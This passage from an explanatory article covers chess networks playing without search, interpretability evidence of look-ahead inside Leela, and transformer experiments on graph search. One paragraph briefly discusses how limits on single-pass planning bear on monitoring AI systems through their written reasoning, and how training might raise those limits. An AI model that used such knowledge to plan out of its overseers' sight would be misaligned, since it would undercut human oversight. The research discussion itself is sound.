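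Better networks also make search stronger. Monroe and colleagues put BT4 into the full Leela program and played it against a version with an older convolutional network of similar size. The BT4 version was stronger by 105 to 112 points at three speeds. Without search, BT4 led the older network by 278 points using the policy and 298 using the evaluation. Search apparently made up for some of the older network's weaknesses, but far from all of them. About half the games between the full programs were draws, which may also have narrowed the gap. Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks later won several computer tournaments ahead of Stockfish.

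In some positions, a network's learned knowledge is more useful than an enormous search. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, losing against Stockfish, set up a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break down. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated the position as seven pawns in its favor, and its estimate stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves. The 243-million-parameter Chessformer gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and put the chance of a draw at 76%. Search has trouble with fortresses because it can look many moves ahead without reaching the end of the game, and every position along the way looks winning by piece count.

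### Mates in one to five

Forced checkmates are a good test of playing without search, because every solution has a known length. A mate in five takes nine single moves, five by the winner and four in reply. Lin, Jin and colleagues (*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, 2026) and Miłosz and colleagues both tested BT4's policy on thousands of forced-mate puzzles, with one forward pass per move.

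| Length of the mate | Lin and colleagues | Miłosz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| 3 moves | 89.0% | 92.6% |
| 4 moves | 77.6% | 77.2% |
| 5 moves | 70.7% | 58.0% |

The two studies differ most on mates in five. Miłosz and colleagues used only puzzles in which the mate takes exactly five moves, because the Lichess category also includes longer mates.

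Part of the decline comes from the scoring. A mate in five counts as solved only if the network gets every move right, and a longer solution has more moves to get wrong. We can roughly estimate how often the network finds the first move alone. After a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If those positions are as hard as other mates in four, the network must find the first move about 75% of the time, since 0.75 × 77.2% is about 58%. The same calculation gives about 83% for the first move of a mate in four, 94% for a mate in three and 99% for a mate in two. So the first move gets gradually harder to find as the mate gets longer, but even in a mate in five the network finds it far more often than it would by guessing among 30 or so legal moves.

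The network's failures in short calculations are in some ways more surprising. Lin and colleagues show a position where BT4 gives a probability of 28.8% to a queen move that delivers immediate checkmate and 35.8% to a pawn capture, so it would play the capture. A program that tried each legal move and checked for checkmate could never make this mistake.

When BT4 chooses the wrong move, the right one is usually its second choice. Miłosz and colleagues looked at 231,739 positions from 100,000 puzzles of all kinds. BT4's first choice was wrong in 6,840 of them (3%), but in 71% of these the correct move was its second choice. The correct move was therefore among its first two choices in about 99% of the positions. This helps explain why search adds so much strength to a good network, since comparing the network's first two or three choices would often be enough.

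A network can get better at chess puzzles while getting worse at playing chess. Miłosz and colleagues trained one copy of BT4 further on puzzle solutions. The share of puzzles it solved rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points. A puzzle always contains a winning or saving move, while most positions in a real game have no such move. DeepMind's 95.4% on puzzles is therefore only indirect evidence of playing strength, and the games are the better measure.

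They also trained copies of BT4 through self-play without search, reasoning that a move that works well with search behind it may not be the best choice for a player that can't search. The largest gain was about 17 points, and they warn that even this may be partly luck, since they tried many settings. At least for BT4, a short period of training without search did little to close the gap.

### How far behind the best engines?

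The strongest searchless result here is BT4's rating of 2466 on DeepMind's scale. Stockfish 16 reached 2935 on the same scale with 1.5 seconds per position, so BT4 would be expected to score about 6% against it.

The gap to today's best programs is probably larger. Monroe and colleagues note that Stockfish 17 gained around 46 points over version 16, and tournament games allow far more than 1.5 seconds per move. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) cites a rating list from April 2026 with Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444. Those ratings are on a different scale, so subtracting 2466 from them would be meaningless.

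A good network without search can beat a weak one with it. *CHSM8* tested ChessLFM, a 2026 chess network that can add a search three moves deep. The search raised its rating from 1687 to 2001 but took about 30 times as long per move. Three searchless networks introduced in the same paper scored between 48% and 60% against ChessLFM with search, using one forward pass per move.

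## Do these networks use rules of thumb or look ahead internally?

We can't tell from BT4's success with forced mates whether it recognises patterns or works out what happens after a move. Anna, Ben and Carla found the same knight move in three different ways, so even a perfect puzzle score wouldn't show how a network found its moves. Researchers have therefore looked at what happens inside the networks.

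Most of this work concerns an older Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. In some sharp positions, it uses information about its own later moves to choose its current move. There is much less evidence that it compares several lines.

### Reading and altering activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes between input and output. After every layer, this Leela network has a list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores in a particular square's list.

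One method is to train a probe, a small model that predicts something, such as a future move, from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the activations contain that information, but the network may never use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing. The probe may also do much of the computation itself, so researchers train the same probe on a network with random weights for comparison.

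Other methods alter the activations and measure how the output changes. In activation patching, researchers run the network on two slightly different positions, copy the activations of one square from one run into the other, and let the rest of the computation continue. If the output changes a lot, that square held information that mattered for the choice. In ablation, they set part of the network, such as the connection between two squares, to zero.

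Altering activations can also be misleading. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a second circuit may do the same job as the damaged one, hiding the damaged circuit's importance, and that copied activations may not fit their new context. Results are therefore more convincing when patching and ablation agree, and when similar changes to unrelated parts of the network have little effect.

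### The knight puzzle inside Leela

Jenner and colleagues looked for positions that are hard to solve without look-ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and used a tiny Leela network with 390,000 parameters to remove the easy ones. They kept a puzzle only if the tiny network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10% and the large network gave each at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, so that there was one expected line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained.

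Anna, Ben and Carla's knight puzzle is one of them. The knight moves to g6, the pawn on h7 takes it, and the rook then gives mate from h4 because the pawn no longer shields the king on h8. The network receives only the starting position, in which h4 is empty. If it looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

For patching, Jenner and colleagues needed a second position that differed in one important detail. They generated a few hundred small changes, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece, and chose one that made the large network drop the knight move but barely affected the tiny network. In this puzzle, the change was on h6, between h4 and the black king. They then patched one square at a time. In the early layers, patching h6 had the largest effect, since only that square differed between the two boards. In the middle layers, the largest effect came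 from h4, where the rook will land, and in the late layers from g6, where the knight lands.

The same pattern appeared across the whole set of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured the effects in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. (They count moves by both sides, so the third move is the solver's second.) Patching the most damaging of the 61 other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the first move's destination, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 37%.

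The second line of evidence comes from attention heads, the channels through which squares exchange information. The network has 24 in each layer, and each has a table of 64 × 64 weights that set how much information every square draws from every other. One head, which Jenner and colleagues call L12H12, often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's, from h4 to g6 in the example. Setting the single weight for this connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero reduced the log odds far less.

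Other heads follow the way pieces move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 that link squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with more than three moves, they cut the connections leading out of the third move's destination in the heads for the piece that would land there. If a rook was going to that square, the rook heads could no longer link it to the squares the rook would attack from there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while cutting the same connections in heads for other pieces had little effect. This is perhaps the best evidence that the network works out consequences, because the effect depended on a piece that hadn't yet reached that square.

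Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land, given the first move's destination. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe on a random network. The claim that a probe can read out the best move two turns ahead is based on this result. But the 92% is for predicting the destination square in puzzles that the network solves and that have one clear line, so we can't expect the same accuracy in other positions.

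The three results support one another but leave gaps. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that some puzzles showed no effect, although the effects were often large where they appeared. Removing the information that the probe uses damaged the network's play, but so did random changes of similar size. The team also had no way to make the network choose a different move by editing its activations to represent different future moves.

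A plan depends on the opponent's reply, yet patching the square of that reply had little effect on its own. Jenner and colleagues had selected for obvious replies, and they suggest that the replies may have been too obvious to matter.

Each of these experiments follows a single line of play. A network could examine its most promising line and, if that line fails, fall back on a move that usually looks safe. That would be look-ahead without search, and Jenner and colleagues claim only look-ahead.

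### Could the network be recognising long patterns?

A chess player who commented on an online summary by Jenner and colleagues argued that even calling this look-ahead overstates what the network does, because it may have learned patterns that span several moves. For example, it could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training it would learn the exceptions, such as a black bishop that can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a black knight that guards h4. A network that relied on such patterns would also need information about h4, so patching that square would damage its play as much as if it looked ahead.

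The two explanations predict different behavior in unfamiliar combinations. Suppose no game in the training data contained a bishop blocking this particular mate. A network that had learned only the pattern would still sacrifice the knight, but a network that looked ahead could detect the block by combining what it had learned about rook checks and bishop moves in general.

Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary between the two. A network might learn the pattern for these exact squares, for these squares and their mirror image, or for any piece that lands on g6 while the h7 pawn has to shield the king. Each version is more general than the last, and a sufficiently general pattern is hard to tell apart from an algorithm. Jenner places Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because the same attention heads do similar work in many positions.

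Patching and probing can't by themselves settle whether these networks use rules of thumb or look ahead. They show which information affects a move in familiar kinds of puzzle, but not whether the network could handle a combination that is new to it.

The same critic later tested the network on composed chess problems, which are designed to be surprising and look unlike positions from real games. In 1,895 of these problems, White had exactly one winning move, and the network chose it slightly more than half the time. It solved longer mates more often than shorter ones. On average, it put White's chance of winning at only about 40% when it chose the right move, regardless of the length of the mate, and about 30% when it chose a wrong one. A player who had seen the mate would be almost certain of winning, so the network seems to have picked many of the right moves without seeing why they worked.

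The Jenner team answered that the problems may be too hard for the network, which would then get some first moves right because they look natural. That explanation is less likely for the team's own puzzles, where the tiny network failed to find the moves. In those puzzles, patching the future squares also lowered the larger network's estimate of its winning chances, so its evaluation depended on future moves.

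Both results can be right. The network appears to look ahead in puzzles from real games, but to do so badly or not at all in artificial ones. A search algorithm would transfer better to artificial puzzles, so the difference fits Jenner's picture of a mechanism made partly of learned patterns.

Tests on another network gave similar results. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters and tested it on positions very different from its training data (*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*). It consistently chose legal moves and found good moves in unusual puzzles, which rules out simple memorisation. But it was weaker than programs that search in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting squares of the pieces.

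### Longer lines and alternative lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the same Leela network on longer puzzles. Patching the destination of the fifth move, which is the solver's third, often made the correct first move less likely. For the seventh move, the effect was small, and a probe predicted the move only slightly better than a probe on a random network. The claim that the network considers moves up to the seventh therefore describes the furthest trace Cruz could detect, rather than a depth the network reaches reliably.

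The effects were strongest when the opponent had just captured on the square where the solver's last move landed, as in the knight puzzle, and weakest when the solver's next move captured on the square the opponent had just moved to. This pattern held for both the third and the fifth move, and L12H12 carried information back from both. The network therefore seems to reuse one mechanism at different distances, which is more general than a separate pattern for every line. However, L12H12 mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more active in the rest.

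Cruz also looked for signs that the network considers more than one line. This required puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and the two lines used different squares. About 600 of some four million Lichess puzzles qualified. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move.

This is the closest anyone has come to showing search in Leela. Future moves in both lines affect the choice, and damage to one line makes the network favour the other. However, the probabilities of all moves add up to 100%, so anything that makes one move look worse will make others more likely, even if the network scores every move separately. The groups of puzzles were also small, with 36 to 111 in each. Cruz acknowledges that the tests can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

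Scoring two lines of play separately and choosing the move with the higher score would still be a search, though a very small one. It is unclear whether the network gets the scores by following each line or by recognising a pattern in each.

Jenner described to Filan an informal test that gave similar evidence. In a few puzzles, two different first moves led to nearly the same checkmate. When the team interfered with one of them, the network still evaluated the position as winning. When they interfered with both, the evaluation fell by more than the two separate effects combined. A network that takes the better of two lines would behave like this, but the team never repeated the test on a large set of puzzles.

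Lin and colleagues studied how BT4 handles competing moves. They approximated each of its layers with a large set of features, most of them inactive in any one position. Many respond to something recognisable, such as a square that an enemy rook covers. They switched features off one at a time to trace which ones affected the probability of a given move. In randomly chosen positions, the most influential features for the network's top two moves overlapped by only 7%. When one move was the clear favourite, the overlap was under 2%. Lin and colleagues interpret this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves.

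The low overlap shows that BT4 scores several moves in parallel, but not that it looks ahead to what follows any of them. A network that used only rules of thumb could also apply different rules to different moves.

Their main example, the position from the last section in which BT4 prefers a pawn capture to an immediate checkmate with the queen on h7, looks more like rules of thumb. The network does take relevant facts into account. A white bishop supports the queen on h7, and when Lin and colleagues suppressed the features that carry this information, the probability of the mating move fell almost to zero. When they made the network treat h7 as defended by a black rook, it fell from 28.8% to 9.3%.

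But removing White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, raised the probability to 91.7%. BT4 seems to weigh signs for and against the move, some of them irrelevant. In another position, Lin and colleagues did find that kind of look-ahead in the older network, so BT4 probably uses both rules of thumb and look-ahead.

Networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, may come closer to search. These networks are recurrent, so they run the same layers repeatedly and have more serial steps available. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one that seems to extend several plans at once and evaluate them. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also found strong evidence that such a network uses a plan, but no sign that it holds several plans at once or has a mechanism for choosing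 between them.

### Correct moves that the last layers discard

A network that looks ahead successfully may still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move the older Leela network would choose after each layer if all later layers were skipped. In some puzzles, the move read out at a middle layer was correct but the final move was wrong. They call these forgotten puzzles. Using the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones.

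With 15 layers, one might produce the right move by chance, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's destination again had an unusually large effect, and cutting the single connection in L12H12 again reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The effects of patching and ablation were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, but look-ahead was clearly present in many of these positions.

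Most of the moves the network discarded were aggressive. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. To test whether a bias toward safe moves was the cause, Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations one layer before the end so that the opponent's threats had less influence on the network's choice of move. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

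This shows that a preference for safe moves plays a part, but it is weaker evidence that the network had already worked out the solution. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change also let the network solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions are often sacrifices, so a network that takes more risks will solve more puzzles whether or not it has computed the whole line. The change let the network solve 519 new puzzles but made it fail 129 that it had previously solved.

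The preference for safe moves may well be useful in most positions, because it protects a player who can't check every sacrifice, but it does harm when the sacrifice works. Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the training method itself favours the wrong moves. On the forgotten puzzles, they ran the kind of search that produces Leela's training data, and the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average. Training would therefore have rewarded the correct move if these positions had come up.

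Another of their results concerns the difference between following one line and comparing several. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it chose. A program that tried both moves and compared the network's evaluations would therefore almost always have picked the correct one. In these puzzles, the network could rank the two positions correctly when given each one as input, but failed to make that comparison within a single forward pass.

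### How much does look-ahead matter in ordinary play?

The positions in these studies are far from typical. Jenner and colleagues began with puzzles, which already have more tactics than most positions in a game, and kept only 2.5% of them. In 83% of the puzzles they kept, compared with 47% before the selection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were noticeably weaker in the other 17%, where cutting the special connection in L12H12 did less damage than cutting all the head's other connections.

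This selection makes sense for testing whether look-ahead exists at all, since a puzzle that a tiny network can solve is little evidence either way. But it means we can't use the effect sizes to estimate how often the network looks ahead in a game. Jenner reports that the mechanisms seem "much less prevalent in random states", and points out that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in normal positions, which add up over a game. In reply to the critic, the Jenner team called it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of the network's strength.

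The look-ahead mechanism may still run in quiet positions without affecting the result. In the conversation with Filan, Jenner guessed that such circuits are hard for a network to turn off completely. When a rule of thumb already gives the right move, removing the look-ahead wouldn't change the result, so patching wouldn't detect it.

Sandmann and colleagues rated the play of the network's preferred moves at different layers. The rating was only 1117 three layers before the end, 1670 one layer before the end, and 2268 for the full network. Most of the improvement comes around or soon after the point where information about future moves reaches the square of the present move, which would fit a real contribution from look-ahead in whole games. But the late layers also add the preference for safety and probably much else, and training never required the earlier layers to produce a playable move.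 A more direct test would be to cut the connections that carry future moves, let the network play complete games, and count how many Elo points it loses.

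## Can a transformer learn to search within one forward pass?

Nobody knows how many steps a given chess move requires, so researchers can't use chess to measure how many steps a network can work through in one forward pass. They therefore also train transformers on artificial problems about graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) joined by links. They can set exactly how many steps each problem requires, generate as many problems as they like, and design them so that rules of thumb don't work.

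### The star graph

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced a very simple problem of this kind. A star graph has a start node in the centre and several branches of equal length. The model receives the links in random order, the start, and a goal at the end of one branch. Suppose the start is 12, the goal is 40, and the links are

19–40, 12–4, 2–35, 12–16, 31–8, 27–19, 12–27, 16–2, 4–31.

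The first step from node 12 must go to 4, 16 or 27. We can't tell which is right by looking at these three nodes, because each has two links and begins a branch of three nodes, and the numbers are random labels. We have to trace back from the goal, node 40. Node 40 links only to 19, 19 also links to 27, and 27 links to the start. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) counts this as three steps, one for each link between goal and start. A model that just picks a neighbour of the start at random will be right a third of the time.

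A model could also search by following all three branches outward and comparing where they end. Tracing back follows a single line, so it is only look-ahead, but it takes just as many sequential steps.

### The Clever Hans cheat

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models to write the whole path from start to goal through a graph. They used transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, a network with a different design. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs of one size and shape, then tested it on new graphs of the same kind. On graphs with d branches, the models were right about 1/d of the time, no better than guessing.

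The cause is that during training, a language model sees the correct text up to the token it has to predict. In the example, it has to write 12, 27, 19, 40. By the time it predicts 19, it can already see 27, so it only has to look up where the link from 27 leads. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Only the choice of 27 still requires planning, so the model no longer learns how to plan from the rest of the path.

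That one choice is hard to learn by itself because partial success doesn't improve the score. Suppose the model has to chain five operations and has ten candidates for each, which makes 100,000 combinations. A single wrong operation leads to an arbitrary node, so a method with four correct operations scores no better than one with none. Training therefore lacks the small improvements it normally works through.

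To test whether the models were relying on a shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a random neighbour of the start node as the first step. The models nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

Models learned the task much better when they had to write the path backwards, from goal to start. But this turns the path into a series of written steps, so it doesn't show what fits into one forward pass. In a more relevant experiment, Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the correct path during training, so the models had to predict every node from the graph alone. Most couldn't learn even the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs they learned a method that also worked on new problems. So the architecture wasn't the obstacle, at least for those graphs. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, also attributes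 the failure to too much supervision, and finds that ordinary language-model architectures can solve the task if the training changes.

### Merging sets of reachable nodes

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) had much more success by choosing the training problems carefully. Their graphs have one-way links that never form a loop, though paths can branch and rejoin. The model has to output the next node on a path from start to goal. The depth of a problem is roughly how many steps ahead the model must search to tell the right path from the wrong ones.

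If a graph's arrows are random, most problems have a depth of one or two, and deeper ones become exponentially rarer. A model trained on such graphs did badly on deep problems. The team therefore generated balanced training data, in which every depth up to 20 was equally common and simple heuristics didn't help. After 883 million examples, a transformer with only six layers solved nearly all new problems at every depth, including those on star graphs.

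To find out how six layers could cover 20 steps, Saparov and colleagues altered individual attention weights and traced which ones affected the answer. They found that the list of numbers for each node records a set of nodes reachable from that node. Each layer merges this set with the set of a node at its edge.

This is pointer doubling with sets in place of single pointers. Each layer can double the reach, so five doublings are enough for 32 steps.

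The model didn't always merge the largest sets available. It had more layers than the training problems needed, so training didn't require it to. That may be why another model, trained on depths up to 12, could handle 13 and 14 but nothing deeper.

Saparov and colleagues trained an eight-layer model 14 times for each graph size, and the share of runs that learned the task still fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models did not consistently need fewer examples. When the model wrote out the search one node at a time, three layers were enough for every graph size the team tried, but training still became harder on larger graphs.

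They conclude that larger models probably won't learn to search reliably with standard training. That conclusion is rather strong, because all their models were tiny compared with today's language models, and they acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently. But their models had one advantage over language models, since each token could draw information from every other token, not only from earlier ones.

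### Training on problems within reach

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity, But Only with the Right Data*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) study a simplified transformer that has to decide which pairs of nodes in a graph are connected. A graph's diameter is the longest distance between two connected nodes, measured along the shortest route. They prove that a model with L layers can handle every graph with a diameter up to 3^L, which is 9 for two layers and 27 for three. They also prove that a model with no negative weights must fail on some graph with a diameter of 3^L + 1.

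The reach triples with each layer because attention both compares and copies. Suppose each node has a list of all nodes within r steps. Attention can find an overlap between the lists of two nodes up to 2r steps apart. One node then copies the other's list, which extends r steps further, so its own list covers 3r steps. In experiments, two-layer models answered reliably up to 9 steps and three-layer models up to 27, but no further. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9.

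A model that can represent this method may still learn something else. Ye and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on random graphs of 20 nodes, and it made almost no mistakes on new random graphs. But it failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains of ten nodes, even though connected nodes in such a graph are never more than nine steps apart. They attribute this to the model relying on counting links. In a random graph, two nodes with many links each are usually connected, so counting gives the right answer without tracing a route, but it doesn't work for the two chains.

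The model had learned this heuristic from problems that were too hard. When two connected nodes are further apart than the model can trace, counting links is the only way to get the answer right, so training strengthens it. Once the team removed every training graph with a diameter above 9, the same architecture learned to trace routes and solved the chains. A few graphs beyond the limit did no harm, but making the training too easy did. A one-layer model, whose limit is 3, did best when the training graphs went right up to that limit. It failed on longer chains when the maximum was lower, and struggled to learn the method at all when it was higher.

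### Training at a single depth

Saparov and colleagues' balanced data include both easy and hard problems, so a model can learn to look one step ahead before it has to look ten steps ahead. Xu and colleagues removed this help by training each model on star graphs of a single depth. They asked only for the first node on the path, which rules out the Clever Hans cheat. They also left out depth two, where the answer is the node next to the goal.

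The smallest model had eight layers and started from random weights. The others, OpenAI's GPT-4o and open Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, were language models already trained on ordinary text.

| Model | Training examples for each type of graph | Deepest problems learned |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 3 steps |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 10,000 | 3 steps |
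| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 2,000 | 4 steps |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 10,000 | 4 steps |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 2,000 | 5 steps |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 steps |

The small transformer learned three-step problems with two to five branches, which contradicts the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported. It never learned four-step problems. Too few layers can't be the reason, because eight layers would be enough even if each layer handled only one step, and versions with 16 or 32 layers also failed.

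The model first learned to name any neighbour of the start node, which is no better than guessing. Then its accuracy on new graphs either jumped to nearly 100% or stayed the same while the model memorised its training examples. We would expect a sudden jump if partly correct methods give no improvement.

When the small transformer succeeded with three or more branches, its attention concentrated on the links between goal and start. With four or five branches, its attention was near the goal in the early layers and moved towards the start in later ones, so the model was probably tracing a single path back from the goal. But attention weights show only where a model draws information from, so this is weaker evidence than patching and ablation gave for Leela.

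OpenAI doesn't let outsiders train GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, so Xu and colleagues put three solved examples in the prompt instead. They also switched off the model's written reasoning. With the examples, it did better than guessing at up to seven steps, compared with five without them, but it was far from reliable at seven. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1, it averaged 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six.

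### Finding a method and carrying it out

Models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Yet Qwen 3 32B and GPT-4o, after training only on five-step problems, did better than guessing on problems of up to eight steps. (Xu and colleagues give eight as the overall limit, although their detailed results imply nine for GPT-4o.) So these models could apply a method at depths where direct training had failed to teach it.

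The models' mistakes support this. Beyond their training depth, they often named a node on the correct branch but too close to the goal, such as 19 instead of 27 in the example. They seem to have traced back correctly but stopped too early. Such answers made up 95% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's errors.

When Xu and colleagues trained models to write every node on the way back from the goal, all four Qwen models solved 20-step problems almost perfectly after about 20 training updates. The team then trained the small transformer to write fewer and fewer of these steps, until it had to answer at once. It reached six steps in a single forward pass on graphs with two branches, twice its earlier limit, but still managed only three steps on graphs with three to five branches.

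The limits in the table are uncertain. At five steps, Qwen 3 32B learned graphs with four or five branches but not those with two, three or ten. GPT-4o learned all of these except the graphs with four branches. Fewer branches shouldn't make the problem harder, so luck probably plays a part, and repeated training runs might reach greater depths. Xu and colleagues report that more data didn't raise the limit for the open models, but they can't rule out that it would for GPT-4o, which had very few examples.

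### Learning from easy problems first

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer can represent a method that it would practically never learn from hard problems alone. Each problem lists k rearrangements of N items and asks where one item ends up. The model also has to learn hidden rearrangements, which come between the listed ones and are the same in every problem.

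A transformer needs only log₂ k + 1 layers to combine k rearrangements, or five layers for 16, because it can combine them in pairs, then pairs of pairs. But Wang and colleagues prove that if a learner trains only on full-length problems and relies on average statistics of the data, as training by gradual adjustment roughly does, the data or computation it needs grows exponentially with k. This is because a method that gets only some of the rearrangements right gives answers almost unrelated to the correct ones, much as in the star graph.

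If the training data also include problems of length 1, 2, 4 and so on, the resources needed for training grow only polynomially. One layer learns to handle a single rearrangement, the next learns to combine two of these results, and each later layer doubles the length the model can handle. The easy problems can come first or be mixed in with the hard ones from the start. In an experiment with a standard transformer, training on problems of length 4 alone failed, while training on a mixture of lengths 1, 2 and 4 succeeded.

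This probably explains most of the difference between Saparov and colleagues' six-layer model, which looked 20 steps ahead, and the much larger GPT-4o, which looked only five ahead. The small model trained on every depth up to 20, while GPT-4o trained on one depth at a time. But the theorem is about a different task, and language models don't start from scratch. GPT-4o could solve some four-step problems before Xu and colleagues trained it, so its earlier training must have taught it some of the method.

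Xu and colleagues see their results as good news for people who monitor AI systems by reading their written reasoning, because a model that can't plan deeply in one pass has to write its plans down. How reassuring this is depends on how the model is trained. A developer who included problems of gradually increasing difficulty might considerably raise the limit on planning in one pass, perhaps unintentionally.

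### When the graph is familiar

Every problem in these experiments comes with a new graph, so a model can't benefit from having seen a particular graph before. Expertise usually concerns something that stays the same, like the rules of chess or the streets of a city. Two other studies let a model learn one fixed graph during training and left it out of the prompt.

Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained small transformers to predict whether a path leads from one node of a graph to another, then tested them on pairs of nodes left out of training. One type of graph was a grid whose arrows lead only right or up, so a path exists exactly when neither coordinate decreases. For example, a path leads from (2, 3) to (5, 4) but not to (5, 1). A model that learns the coordinates can answer by comparing two pairs of numbers, however long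 the path is. On a grid of 100 nodes, the models became almost perfect.

The models did worse when the 100 nodes formed ten separate chains, with about 80% accuracy. Larger models did better on grids but not on these chains. Roy and Saparov suggest that separate chains are harder to describe with a few coordinates, but two are enough for any number of chains. If node j of chain c has the coordinates (10c + j, j − 10c), moving forward along a chain of ten nodes raises both coordinates, while switching to another chain always raises one and lowers the other.

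A shortage of examples may matter more. A 10-by-10 grid contains 2,925 pairs with a path from the first node to the second, while ten chains of ten nodes contain only 450. Accuracy fell to about 60% when the ten chains had five nodes each (100 such pairs) and rose to nearly 100% when they had 20 (1,900 pairs).

Star graphs also become much easier when they are familiar. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had transformers memorise the links of a single star graph with up to 50,000 nodes. They also trained the models to name the first step on the path to the end of a branch, using 75% of the branches. On the other branches, the models named the correct first step with up to 100% accuracy, even when the path was six to ten steps long.

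The models didn't need to trace the path, because training had made the lists of numbers for nodes on the same branch similar to one another. A model could pick the neighbour of the start whose list best matched the goal's, which replaces up to ten sequential steps with one comparison. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues fixed the lists at their random starting values, the models failed to learn the task.

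The similar lists appeared even when the models trained only on single links. Noroozizadeh and colleagues can't fully explain this, because a plain table of links would fit the same data and is quicker to learn. The models had learned which distant nodes belong together before anyone asked them for a route. They would have to learn this again for a graph with different links.

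## How much training replaces how much search, and where does it fail?

The rules of a board game stay the same, so a program can keep learning from its own searches. Researchers have measured how much search a given amount of training replaces.

### How search becomes skill

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), Anthony, Tian and Barber described the loop behind programs like AlphaZero, which they called expert iteration. The apprentice is a neural network that chooses a move immediately, and the expert is a tree search guided by the network. The apprentice plays games to produce positions. The expert searches each position and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusts the network to imitate that move, so the next search starts from a better network and finds even better moves.

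The loop can stall in two ways. If the search plays no better than the network alone, the network has nothing to learn from it. If the network can't closely match the search's play, most of the improvement from searching is lost before the next round.

Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They started with a Monte Carlo tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move, using random playouts and no network. A network trained on about 400,000 of the moves this search chose then played against it without searching and won 87 of 162 games. One forward pass had replaced 10,000 simulations, although random playouts are a crude way to judge a position.

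Next they put the network inside the search, which then won 97% of games against the plain version with the same number of simulations. Consulting the network halved the search's speed, but this mattered little, because doubling the plain search's simulations gave it a score of only 56% against the undoubled version. By the Elo formula, 97% corresponds to a lead of about 600 points and 56% to about 42. The plain search would therefore need about 14 doublings to catch up, even if each one helped as much as the first.

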